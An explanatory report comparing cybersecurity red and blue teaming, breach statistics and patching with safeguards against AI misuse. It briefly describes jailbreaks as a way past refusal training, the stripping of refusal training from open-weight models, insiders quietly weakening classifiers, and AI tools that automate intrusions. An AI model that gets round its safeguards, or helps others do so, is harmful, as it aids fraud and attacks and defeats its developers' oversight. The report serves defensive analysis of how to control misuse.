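# Cybersecurity practice as a model for controlling AI misuse: red teams, blue teams and persistent breaches

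## Red teams, blue teams and the case for copying them

In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. A blue team tries to prevent attacks on those systems, detect the ones it cannot prevent and respond to the ones it detects. Banks, armies, ministries and software firms pay for both. In the past few years, the companies that build large AI models have adopted these terms and much of the practice to stop people from using the models to commit fraud, break into computers or make weapons. How well this can work depends partly on how well the practice works in computer security, where well-defended organisations still suffer breaches (confirmed cases of unauthorised access to their systems or data).

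The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the official US definitions. By NIST's definition, the attackers on a *red team* must show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. NIST defines a *blue team* in two ways. It can be a group that defends an organisation against mock attackers over a significant period and in realistic conditions, with a neutral "white team" as referee, or a group of consultants who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. Companies ordinarily use "blue team" to mean their security staff, who face real attackers all year. Many of these staff work in a security operations centre, where analysts read the alerts from monitoring software, discard the false positives (harmless events flagged as attacks) and investigate the rest.

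### From war games to tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz showed the game to the king in 1812, and the army adopted his son's improved version in 1824. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Military maps use the same convention, and *Red Team*, Cancian's (2017) review of Micah Zenko's book of the same name, explains red-teaming as "turning the map around" to think like the enemy.

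In the 1970s, before the practice was called red teaming, "tiger teams" tried to break into computers whose advocates thought them safe enough for American military secrets. Schell took part in these tests as an Air Force officer and described them in *Computer Security* (1979). The team worked as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the information, and in every case it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM 370 that held sensitive procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. Multics, a Honeywell system, had the best security design the team met, but a user could swap a request after the system had checked that it was permissible and before the system executed it. Honeywell corrected all the flaws of this kind that the team reported, but the team then broke into the corrected machine through a flaw that the corrections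 had created.

Schell was campaigning for a rival approach, a small "security kernel" whose soundness engineers could demonstrate, so his examples are hardly a neutral sample. Still, they show that the pattern of attack, repair and renewed attack is old. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and the method spread through government after the attacks of September 2001. Red teaming came late to AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

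### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

Security professionals distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, though people often use "red-teaming" for any authorised attack. A penetration test looks for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with an adversary's tools and techniques. In the standard method described in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, testers start with full knowledge of the system, study it, list the vulnerabilities they expect, and then find out which ones they can exploit. All parties agree on rules of engagement beforehand.

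A red-team exercise tests the whole organisation. The attackers may send deceptive emails, telephone the staff or read a password over someone's shoulder to learn whether the defenders notice. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a strict version for banks and other financial firms. A specialist provider first works out who might attack the firm and how. The testers then imitate those attackers on the live systems that the firm's business depends on. Within the firm, only a small control team knows about the test, because a blue team that had been warned would reveal little about how well it detects attacks on an ordinary day. The test does not produce a pass or fail result. It is expensive enough that firms usually run it every three years.

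A penetration test of a bank's website can reveal a way in, but it shows little about whether the bank's analysts would spot someone using it. Much of what AI companies call red-teaming is closer to a penetration test, because people prompt one component, the model, to see whether it produces something harmful. Majumdar and colleagues criticise this narrowness and note that the field has not agreed on the scope of AI red-teaming or on criteria for assessing it.

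### AI misuse and the usual safeguards

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as by mass-producing convincing scam letters, writing attack code or getting help with a weapon. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose to a nurse who asked in good faith, that is an accident because there is no adversary, and the remedy is a more accurate chatbot. Misuse also differs from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Developers can defend against misuse with a model that reliably follows their rules, but misalignment is a failure of that defence.

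A safeguard is any measure an AI developer takes to stop misuse, and most developers combine several. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Separate models called classifiers flag suspect inputs or outputs so that the system can block them. Misuse monitoring involves looking across many conversations for patterns that no single message reveals. Account bans cut off users caught through monitoring. Access rules reserve some capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

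Almost all of this depends on the model running on the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers, and there is no user account for the developer to close. Only the refusal training is part of the model itself, and further training can remove it.

### The analogy, piece by piece

Hackers and people who misuse AI both probe for weaknesses and switch methods when one fails, so a fixed list of forbidden things will not stop either for long. Unlike a hacker, who has to break in, a misuser is typically a customer with a valid account. That makes misusers less like modern intruders and more like the members of Schell's tiger team, who were also legitimate users trying to get more out of a shared machine than its rules allowed.

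A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. It is roughly the AI counterpart of a software vulnerability, but more precisely it corresponds to an exploit, the means by which an attacker uses a flaw. The flaw itself lies somewhere in the model's parameters. This matters for repair because Honeywell's engineers could locate the gap between Multics' check of a request and its execution, whereas the flaw behind a jailbreak usually has no single location that engineers can inspect.

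Misuse monitoring at an AI company is the counterpart of a security operations centre. Analysts in both jobs search large volumes of mostly innocent activity for rare hostile acts, but they see different parts of the crime. An intruder in a bank's network does at least some of the damage on machines that the bank can inspect. When a fraudster asks an AI model for a persuasive letter, the company sees the request but not the victim opening the letter.

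A patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability, corresponds to retraining a model. The 2023 forum post *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* describes a procedure, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a red team looks for a situation where a trained model would fail disastrously. If the team finds one, the developers add the transcript to the training process, and the cycle continues until the team finds nothing. The match with patching is loose because a typical patch alters a few lines of code, while retraining adjusts the model's behaviour as a whole and may leave close variants of a jailbreak working. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that nobody has a fix for many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems. Even when a red team finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a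 model is safe. The same forum post cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that red teams do not catch all the flaws that real users find after release.

The analogy is closest when it compares an ordinary company's employees with an AI company's, since both are people at work. Both are also insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises. A bank's administrator can sell a password or ignore an alert, and an AI company's engineer can copy the model or quietly weaken a classifier. Yet Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts do not take insider risks into account.

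### Who draws the comparison, and who doubts it

Security specialists compare AI safety to cybersecurity because they want AI companies to use existing security practice instead of reinventing it. Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt that field's decades of experience with testing and reporting. Alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as their developers intend, borrowed from security the habit of assuming an adversary. Christiano wrote that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", partly because he expects an adversary to engineer any serious failure before it arises naturally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI, compared designing a safe system to doing cryptography against an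 intelligent opponent. Both comparisons treat a machine as something like an adversary. The analogy is easier to apply to misuse, where the adversary is a person, as in cybersecurity.

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if nobody designs a system to withstand a certain kind of failure, the system will have that failure. Its author, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000, therefore asked software teams to write at least three "abuser stories" for every planned feature, describing how someone might misuse it. For example, a customer might order more items than the computer can count, or pay minus $100 and then ask for a refund.

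The author also argues that such discipline has not been enough. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, the author found scalable solutions for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. These solutions often denied programmers a dangerous ability, such as direct control of memory. The author also guesses that if finding a flaw earned a million-dollar reward, at most a few non-trivial programs could go a year without a payout. On this view, software security is far easier than AI alignment, and the industry still has not solved it.

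The post draws on one career, its figures are personal estimates, and it concerns the alignment of human-level or superhuman AI. Its first claim also applies to misuse, since no developer will end up by luck with a model that withholds weapons advice. The ranking of difficulty applies less well, because a company trying to stop swindlers faces people of ordinary ability and can do a great deal of good without stopping all of them. The favoured remedy is awkward to apply to AI. Removing a model's ability to write code would stop it from writing malicious code, but code is one of the main things customers pay for.

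The main doubt about the analogy is whether a flaw in a language model can be defined as clearly as one in software. A software vulnerability breaks a rule that somebody can state. Users of the Air Force's IBM machine were not supposed to see each other's passwords, so when the tiger team saw them, it had clearly found a flaw. A language model has no written specification of this kind. Its developer may forbid help with poisoning, but the same explanation of how a toxin acts can help a medical student or a murderer, so whether the answer was a failure depends on who asked. *Security Mindset* comes close to conceding this point for alignment, doubting that its problems have been "specified clearly enough that a test suite can be developed for them".

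The doubt is serious, but it proves less than it seems to, because ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. The IBM machine was working correctly when it printed a file on request, but its designers had overlooked what that function meant for security. The tiger team judged the result against a general policy about who may see what. AI developers can write general policies too, and few judges would disagree about step-by-step instructions for a nerve agent. Judgment is harder when the answer depends on the purpose of a request and the text does not reveal that purpose. The analogy therefore probably holds better for weapons work than for fraud or hacking, where a harmful request can look just like office correspondence or routine system administration.

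A security practice is worth copying if it reduces harm in cybersecurity and the conditions that make it work there also hold for AI misuse.

Finding flaws is not enough to pass the first test. Cancian recalls that the red team of the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of critical security shortcomings before September 2001, and that the agency's leaders did not act. The second test can give either result. A penetration test is useful when the owner can say what the system must not do, when somebody can repair what the testers find, and when the repair reaches the copies in use. Jailbreaks put the first two conditions in doubt, and open-weight models do not meet the third. But a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can meet the third more easily than most software vendors, because it can change the model for every user at once without waiting for customers to install a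 patch.

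## How often defended organisations are breached

Nobody keeps a complete count of breaches. Governments and survey firms publish figures every year, but all of them leave out undetected intrusions, and most include incidents without unauthorised access, such as unsuccessful scam emails. In the best British survey, the share of businesses affected in a year is 43% on the broadest definition and 3% on a narrow one.

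### British businesses

The survey comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissions it with the Home Office. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 69% of large businesses (those with at least 250 staff) reported a "breach or attack" in the previous twelve months, and 48% had been victims of a cyber crime. Smaller businesses reported less of both, and fewer of them checked the security risks that their suppliers posed:

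| Size of business | Any "breach or attack" | Any cyber crime | Reviews immediate suppliers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 42% | 17% | 12% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | 24% | 22% |
| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% | 48% |

The research firm Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 educational institutions between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and held 44 longer interviews. It left out sole traders, businesses with no computers or online presence, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities. Random sampling is an advantage because many cyber security surveys cover only the larger firms that employ a security professional. DSIT puts the margin of error for businesses as a whole at 2.6 percentage points or less. The margin for large businesses alone must be wider,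 since they are only part of the sample, so the gap between 65% for medium firms and 69% for large ones may be due to chance.

This survey's "breach or attack" category includes phishing attempts that fail. Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a malicious file, typing a password into a fake website or sending money. Among all businesses, 38% reported phishing. Of those that reported any breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing, up from 45% a year earlier. About 21% of all businesses therefore experienced something other than phishing, often another form of deception, with 12% of businesses reporting impersonation. Only 1% reported ransomware, in which attackers typically lock up an organisation's files and demand payment, down from 3% in each of the two previous years.

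DSIT tries to exclude attacks that software stopped from its count of "cyber crime", but it includes phishing if an employee engaged with the message, for instance by opening an attachment, or if the attackers aimed it at that organisation, for instance by naming a member of staff. A business is therefore counted as a victim even if its bookkeeper deletes a fake invoice addressed to her by name. Such phishing hit 18% of all businesses, while only 3% suffered any other cyber crime. DSIT estimates that British businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year, of which about 70,000 were not phishing.

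The 3% is the survey's closest figure to a breach rate, but it includes denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic without letting anyone in. It also misses cases where an employee typed a password into a fake site and nobody noticed a thief using it. The figure mostly reflects small businesses, because 97% of businesses, excluding sole traders, have fewer than 50 staff. Large businesses suffer cyber crime of all kinds at about two and a half times the average rate, so their rate of serious cyber crime is probably well above 3%.

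Most of these events cost little. Ipsos asked each affected business what its most disruptive breach or attack had cost, and the median was £0 for all businesses and £30 for medium and large ones. Only one affected business in twenty reported a cost above £4,000, or above £10,000 among medium and large businesses. Only 19% of affected businesses reported any negative outcome. Even crimes other than phishing had a median cost of £250.

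These figures are the respondents' own estimates, and DSIT now calls them "perceived" costs because many organisations do not track what an attack costs them. A survey of this size also measures rare, severe losses poorly, as DSIT acknowledges. If attacks ruined one business in ten thousand each year, a random sample of 2,112 would most likely include none of the ruined businesses, even though they could account for most of the money lost. So although the median of £0 is good evidence about a typical firm in a typical year, it is almost no evidence about the worst case. AI misuse has the same gap between typical and worst cases, since one more scam letter does limited harm but a single successful weapons project could be catastrophic.

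### Government totals

DSIT's survey does not cover government departments. In the United States, federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal 2023, according to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. More than a third were "improper usage", such as an employee breaking the rules on using an office computer, so the total does not measure successful intrusions. Agencies classed 11 of the incidents as major, a legal category for those likely to do demonstrable harm to such things as national security, the economy or public confidence. That count leaves out any intrusion that an agency judged to be minor.

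In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 "legacy" systems, old technology that is hard to keep secure, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. These weaknesses do not show that the systems were breached, but a department that cannot gauge how exposed a system is will struggle to say with confidence that nobody has broken into it.

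### American agencies in autumn 2026

Annual totals also don't show how uncertain the individual cases are. Between September and November 2026, news emerged of breaches at several American defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which have more reason than most organisations to protect themselves. An official described what had happened in some of these cases, but the public had only anonymous sources or the attackers' word for the others.

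The largest confirmed loss was at the Pentagon, where a few unauthorised users had access to a system of the Defense Manpower Data Center, one of its main stores of personnel records, from October 2025 to July 2026. According to a defence official quoted in ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026), the exposed files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead ones, and included Social Security numbers and job details. The official said the centre fixed the vulnerability as soon as it discovered the intrusion, and that there was no evidence so far of anyone misusing the data. The lack of evidence is little reassurance, because a foreign intelligence service that had the files would use them quietly to work out who does what in the American military.

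In September a criminal group called ShinyHunters announced that it had broken into the FBI's jobs website and taken personal data on the bureau's staff. *'We Hacked the FBI'* (Cox, 2026) described a sample covering 5,000 alleged agents, with names, addresses, telephone numbers and details of their spouses. The sample supports the claim that the group had a lot of data, but it cannot establish that the group had data on all staff.

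The FBI had reason to doubt ShinyHunters, having warned in May that the group often extracted money with "real or exaggerated claims" of access. It still told staff that it was acting as if the attackers had every employee's information. *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Kash Patel, the bureau's director, confirmed a breach but said it was on a platform managed by an outside vendor. ShinyHunters said that it would not publish the data after all and that the whole affair had been "a marketing campaign". The breach is therefore confirmed, but the size of the theft is the attackers' claim, which the FBI has prudently treated as true without confirming it.

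Another FBI case is less certain. On 20 November CNN reported that hackers had got into the National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing persons and criminal histories that police across the country use. One anonymous source confirmed the report to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and the scope of the problem was unclear. President Trump told Fox News that "it's not good", which appears to confirm that something happened but gives no details.

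Four days later the New York Times reported that intruders had reached a computer system on which American spies analyse public and commercial material, such as news, social media and satellite images. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of that report, names the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as victims. The New York Times relied on anonymous sources, including officials. Associated Press' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026) cites one anonymous source, who gave much the same account and said the issue had been resolved. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, also confirmed the breach through a source. Reports from three newsrooms are stronger evidence than a report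 from one, though their sources may overlap.

All of them agree that the breach did not touch classified information. Nobody has publicly established what the intruders did get, but unclassified information can still be revealing. Ben Bernstein, of the security firm Huntress, told Starks that an adversary who could see what analysts were searching for would learn a good deal about American priorities and blind spots.

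Some of the Times' sources believed the intruders had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer made public in July 2026. It was originally meant to help defenders. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) describes Artex as a platform that can take any large language model and automate several phases of an intrusion. If the sources are right, the breach was a case of AI misuse. Two of them also said the use of Artex was among the early signs pointing to China. This is weak evidence, because the tool is public and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide. The investigators did not know who was responsible.

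The breach at the Treasury is easier to confirm because the agency announced it. On the evening of 24 November, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspected money laundering, posted a notice of "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and said it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. A spokesperson told Greig that investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the databases that hold those reports or the records of who owns companies. The investigation was only a day old, so investigators could still find a much worse breach. No group had claimed the attack.

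These were the best-known cases in a longer series. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) also lists an August ransomware attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which involved a system with information about the targets of its investigations. The bureau called the attack a "major incident". In October hackers took down a platform that all federal bankruptcy courts use, and in November the Department of Agriculture had to switch off systems it uses to handle payments with farmers.

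Breaches are hard to count, even for a reader who follows every report. Greig counts the attack on the crime database as potentially the FBI's second incident of the year. The Associated Press story on the same attack noted that the FBI had also disclosed "suspicious activities" in March on an internal system with information about surveillance, which might make the database attack the third. Starks includes the National Security Agency in a list of recent intrusions at security agencies, but officials quoted by the Times said that an attack did not cause the long outage of that agency's classified network. In the same month, systems failed at Apple, Microsoft and JP Morgan Chase, and air traffic was halted across the country. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages largely to the rush to patch and upgrade systems before hackers with AI tools could attack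 them. If he is right, a count of November's failures would include both attacks and outages caused by efforts to prevent them.

### What the counts miss

Phishing emails inflate the counts, but businesses can report only the breaches they notice, so DSIT warns that its survey probably understates the true level. Only 30% of British businesses monitor what users do on their systems, and the rest could easily miss an intruder. Firms that have suffered a serious attack may also be less willing to take part, although DSIT has no direct evidence of this.

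Surveys and collections of confirmed breaches, such as Verizon's 2026 report, miss breaches that nobody has discovered yet, and discovery can take months. In the Pentagon case, intruders had had access to the Defense Manpower Data Center's records for about eight months by June 2026, and the center still did not know. In SILENTSHIELD, an American government exercise, a red team spent months inside a federal agency before the defenders knew it was there.

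Better detection raises the number of breaches reported. In the information and communication sector, which includes many of the firms with the most computing expertise, 63% of British businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 43% of businesses overall. Criminals may target these firms more often, or the firms may be better at recognising attacks. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. An AI company that starts searching its customers' conversations for misuse will have the same problem. It may find more misuse in the first month than in the whole previous year, even if its customers have not changed.

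A count of affected organisations can stay level while the number of attacks grows. In DSIT's in-depth interviews, people said phishing had become easier to carry out and thought there was more of it, yet the share of businesses reporting any breach or attack was 43% in both of the last two surveys. These findings are compatible because the survey counts a firm once whether it receives ten phishing emails or a thousand. The median business victim of cyber crime suffered three crimes in the year, but the mean was 19, so a minority must have been hit far more often.

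Despite these gaps, a large organisation should expect some compromise. Nearly half of large British businesses fall victim to a cyber crime in a single year, though mostly to phishing, and Greig's list for 2026 includes five of the fifteen American cabinet departments: Defense, Justice, Transportation, Agriculture and the Treasury. Departments of that size run so many systems that a year without a breach in any of them would be remarkable. Clayton had a political interest in calming the public, but he was right about the frequency of such incidents when he called them "part of the American life for a long time".

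Severe loss is much rarer. Four in five affected British businesses reported no negative outcome, and major incidents at American agencies in fiscal 2023 were a tiny fraction of the total. This conclusion is weaker for governments than for businesses, because the damage from a stolen personnel file does not appear in financial accounts and may take years to show.

The counts cannot show how well red teams and blue teams work. In the British figures, large businesses review their suppliers four times as often as micro businesses and suffer far more cyber crime, but the reviews probably don't cause the attacks. The likelier explanation is that large businesses have more money to steal and more employees to deceive, and spend more on defence for that reason. Measuring what the defence achieves would require comparing them with equally attractive businesses that had none, and hardly any such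 businesses exist.

The survey's closest thing to a comparison is a change over time in the information and communication sector. The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack stayed about level, at 69% one year and 63% the next, while the share that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22%. Attackers seem to have kept trying but succeeded less often, and DSIT suggests that the sector's defences could be getting stronger. DSIT may be right, but the evidence covers one sector over one year, with no control group. A blue team can count the attacks it blocked, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded without it.

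## Why professional defence does not keep attackers out

The simplest reason capable defenders fail is that they have so many things to defend. A company with 5,000 employees has at least 5,000 accounts that an attacker might take over, and one is often enough to get inside.

### Many ways in

Let p be the probability that an attacker takes over a particular account within a year. The account stays safe with probability 1 − p. If the fate of one account has no bearing on the others, the probability that all n accounts stay safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The probability of losing at least one is therefore

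1 − (1 − p)^n

A company with 5,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% yearly risk of being compromised, has a 99.3% chance of losing at least one in a year (1 − 0.999^5,000). On average it loses five. Halving the risk per account only lowers the chance to 91.8%, and cutting the risk to a tenth still leaves a 39.3% chance. To get down to 5%, the company would have to reduce the risk per account to about one in 100,000.

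Real failures are not independent. Suppose each account's risk is 0.2% in the half of years when a criminal gang targets the company, and zero in the other years, when nobody does. The company still loses five accounts a year on average, but the chance of losing any in a given year is now 50%. In the extreme case, all the accounts depend on one login server and are compromised together, so there is a 0.1% chance of losing every account. For the same average number of lost accounts, shared causes make breaches rarer and larger. Other kinds of dependence only hurt the defender. An intruder who controls one mailbox can email colleagues from it, which raises the risk to everyone else's account.

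For AI misuse, n is the number of attempts to get round a safeguard. If one attempt in 100,000 works and users make a million attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The attempts are also linked in attackers' favour, because anyone who finds a working jailbreak can publish it for thousands of others to copy.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson did a similar calculation for software flaws. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer for the IRA, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, has 10 million hours. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's. His inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which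 is even worse for the defender. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and will probably still miss the bug Paddy found.

Anderson considered several things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, but they would still cost far less than Brian's operation. Removing many bugs at once would help more, for instance with a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) that prevents a common type of memory error.

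### The race to patch

Once a software maker has issued a patch, its customers have to install it before attackers use the flaw. They have been falling behind, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches it examined, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13%, partly because of a new category for attackers who talk a victim into helping them. Without that category, the figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use passwords after getting in, and abused them at some stage in 39% of the breaches.

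The study covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, counting only cases in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Nearly a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions. The collection can show how breaches happen but not how often, because it has no record of organisations that were not breached. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the previous edition had only 12,195 breaches. The increase does not mean that breaches nearly doubled, because Verizon had recruited more contributors and begun to collect cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns. The share of breaches due to each cause is more informative, though it also depends on which cases come to light. Verizon acknowledges that its sample may contain too much ransomware, since attacks by gangs that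 advertise their victims are easier to count than spying.

The patching figures come from a different source, scans of the machines of more than 13,000 organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time from detection to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. A flaw counts as fully fixed only when an organisation has patched every affected machine, so the 26% leaves out partial repairs. Organisations had done nothing about 16% of the flaws.

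Defenders fell behind despite working harder, so neglect is a poor explanation for the decline. The median organisation had 16 flaws from the government's list to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A second set of scans, which counts each flaw on each machine separately, shows defenders making 63.7 million repairs before the flaw was listed, 30% more than in the previous year. In every year since 2022, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open a week after detection, however well organised the defenders were, and Verizon suggests that this may be close to a practical speed limit. Speed also carries risks, if Jay Clayton was right to blame November's outages largely on rushed patching. Attackers were already using 29% of the listed flaws before anyone had publicly disclosed them, so faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks.

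Defenders who cannot patch every flaw have to choose which ones to patch, and new flaws are not always the most urgent. Of the listed vulnerabilities under almost daily attack, 80% had been on public record since before 2024. How recently attackers used a flaw is a better guide to its urgency than how new it is. In six years of records, the chance that attackers would return to a flaw fell by about half after 30 days without an attack, and by half again after 90 days.

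AI has made both sides faster. Verizon said in the study's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that attackers with AI had cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. This speedup probably explains little of the rise to 31%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* attributes the rise to slow patching and notes that the breaches in the sample came before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding.

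Better evidence on how attackers use AI comes from data Anthropic gave Verizon on 793 users it had sanctioned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the methods of entry they wanted help with, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as a year earlier, so better-written phishing messages had not obviously fooled more organisations. Fewer than 2.5% of all the techniques these users sought help with were rare. At that stage AI was mainly helping people carry out well-known attacks faster.

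Newer models find unknown flaws in large numbers. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) warned that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might discover flaws faster than organisations can patch them. Tenable sells vulnerability-management software, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. But according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs have already forced the closure of two programmes that received reports of flaws. One was for the data-transfer tool cURL, and the other was run by the company HackerOne.

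Anderson's example suggests that defenders could gain more than attackers from AI. If AI gives both men a thousand times as many hours, Paddy finds 1,000 bugs a year. But Brian now has 10 billion hours, ten times what an average bug requires, and misses only about 45 of the million bugs. The chance that Paddy has even one bug that Brian missed is below 5%. The true advantage would be smaller because some bugs are harder to find than others, and it disappears if nobody fixes what Brian finds. Verizon found that even software companies with mature procedures typically take six to seven months to fix half of the weaknesses in the most troublesome categories. The worst category is memory errors, which Anderson hoped a compiler might eliminate. In 2025, 89% of organisations still had to patch them.

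### Suppliers

Some entry points belong to other companies. Suppliers were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's sample, up from 30% a year earlier. These include breaches in which a supplier lost data it was storing for a customer, attackers came in through a supplier's connection to the customer's network, or attackers exploited a flaw in a product running on the customer's own machines. Because of this last group, many of these breaches are also among the 31% that began with an exploited vulnerability, so the two figures cannot be added together.

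The campaign against users of Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, combined several of these routes. Attackers stole the digital keys that connected the tool to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records, and used them to copy the data. The victims included Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler, whose own defences the attackers did not have to defeat. This kind of dependence on a supplier makes breaches large, because one theft can expose many customers at once.

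Suppliers are also slow to fix their security weaknesses. Verizon checked their cloud accounts for missing or faulty multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and found that only 23% of suppliers had corrected all such faults. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

Verizon traces many of the widely reported cases of 2025 to missing multi-factor authentication or to accounts with more permissions than they needed. A customer can often require this authentication and narrow the permissions itself, though it cannot inspect everything its suppliers run.

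### Old systems and unfinished reforms

Old equipment remains in use because replacing it is expensive and disruptive. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's internet scans found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems that were no longer supported and had a control page open to anyone online. Utilities, mines and oil companies use such modems to connect sensors at remote sites. Attackers take over the modems and route attacks on other victims through them, so the owners have little reason to pay for replacements.

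Governments have tried to rely less on keeping attackers outside their networks. Under a "zero trust" design, a network checks every user and device at each request, even those already inside. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2026). Almost all had a full plan, but only five had followed all the federal guidance that GAO checked. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

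FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that agencies were supposed to document their progress toward zero trust on their most valuable and sensitive systems. Thirteen had done so, six had done so partly and three had not. An agency without this record cannot easily tell where to spend money next.

The headline overstates the findings, because GAO mainly assessed planning and documentation. Following the guidance does not make an agency safe. The Department of Transportation was one of the five that had followed all of it, yet it also appears in Greig's list of departments attacked in 2026. The Department of Agriculture, which had to switch off payment systems in November, had not followed all of it. One of the open recommendations listed in GAO's *Information Security* is that the department finish identifying who and what operates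 on its network. Two departments are too few to show whether zero trust works. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) checked security in practice more directly. Auditors looked at eight systems in four agencies and found three key practices fully in place on only three of the systems.

### Who bears the loss

Shortages of staff and money are partly a matter of choice. Anderson argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His main example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because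 they had reason to spend it well.

This argument implies that problems are likely when the people who could protect a system do not suffer if it fails. Anderson gave another example, from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might pay $100 for software to protect the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. Software makers also neglect security because customers tend to choose the product that other people already use, so a company can do better by releasing a flawed program early than by releasing a sound one late. Certification may not correct this if the maker chooses and pays the evaluator, since it can pick the most lenient one. An AI company that hires outside testers for its own model could do the same.

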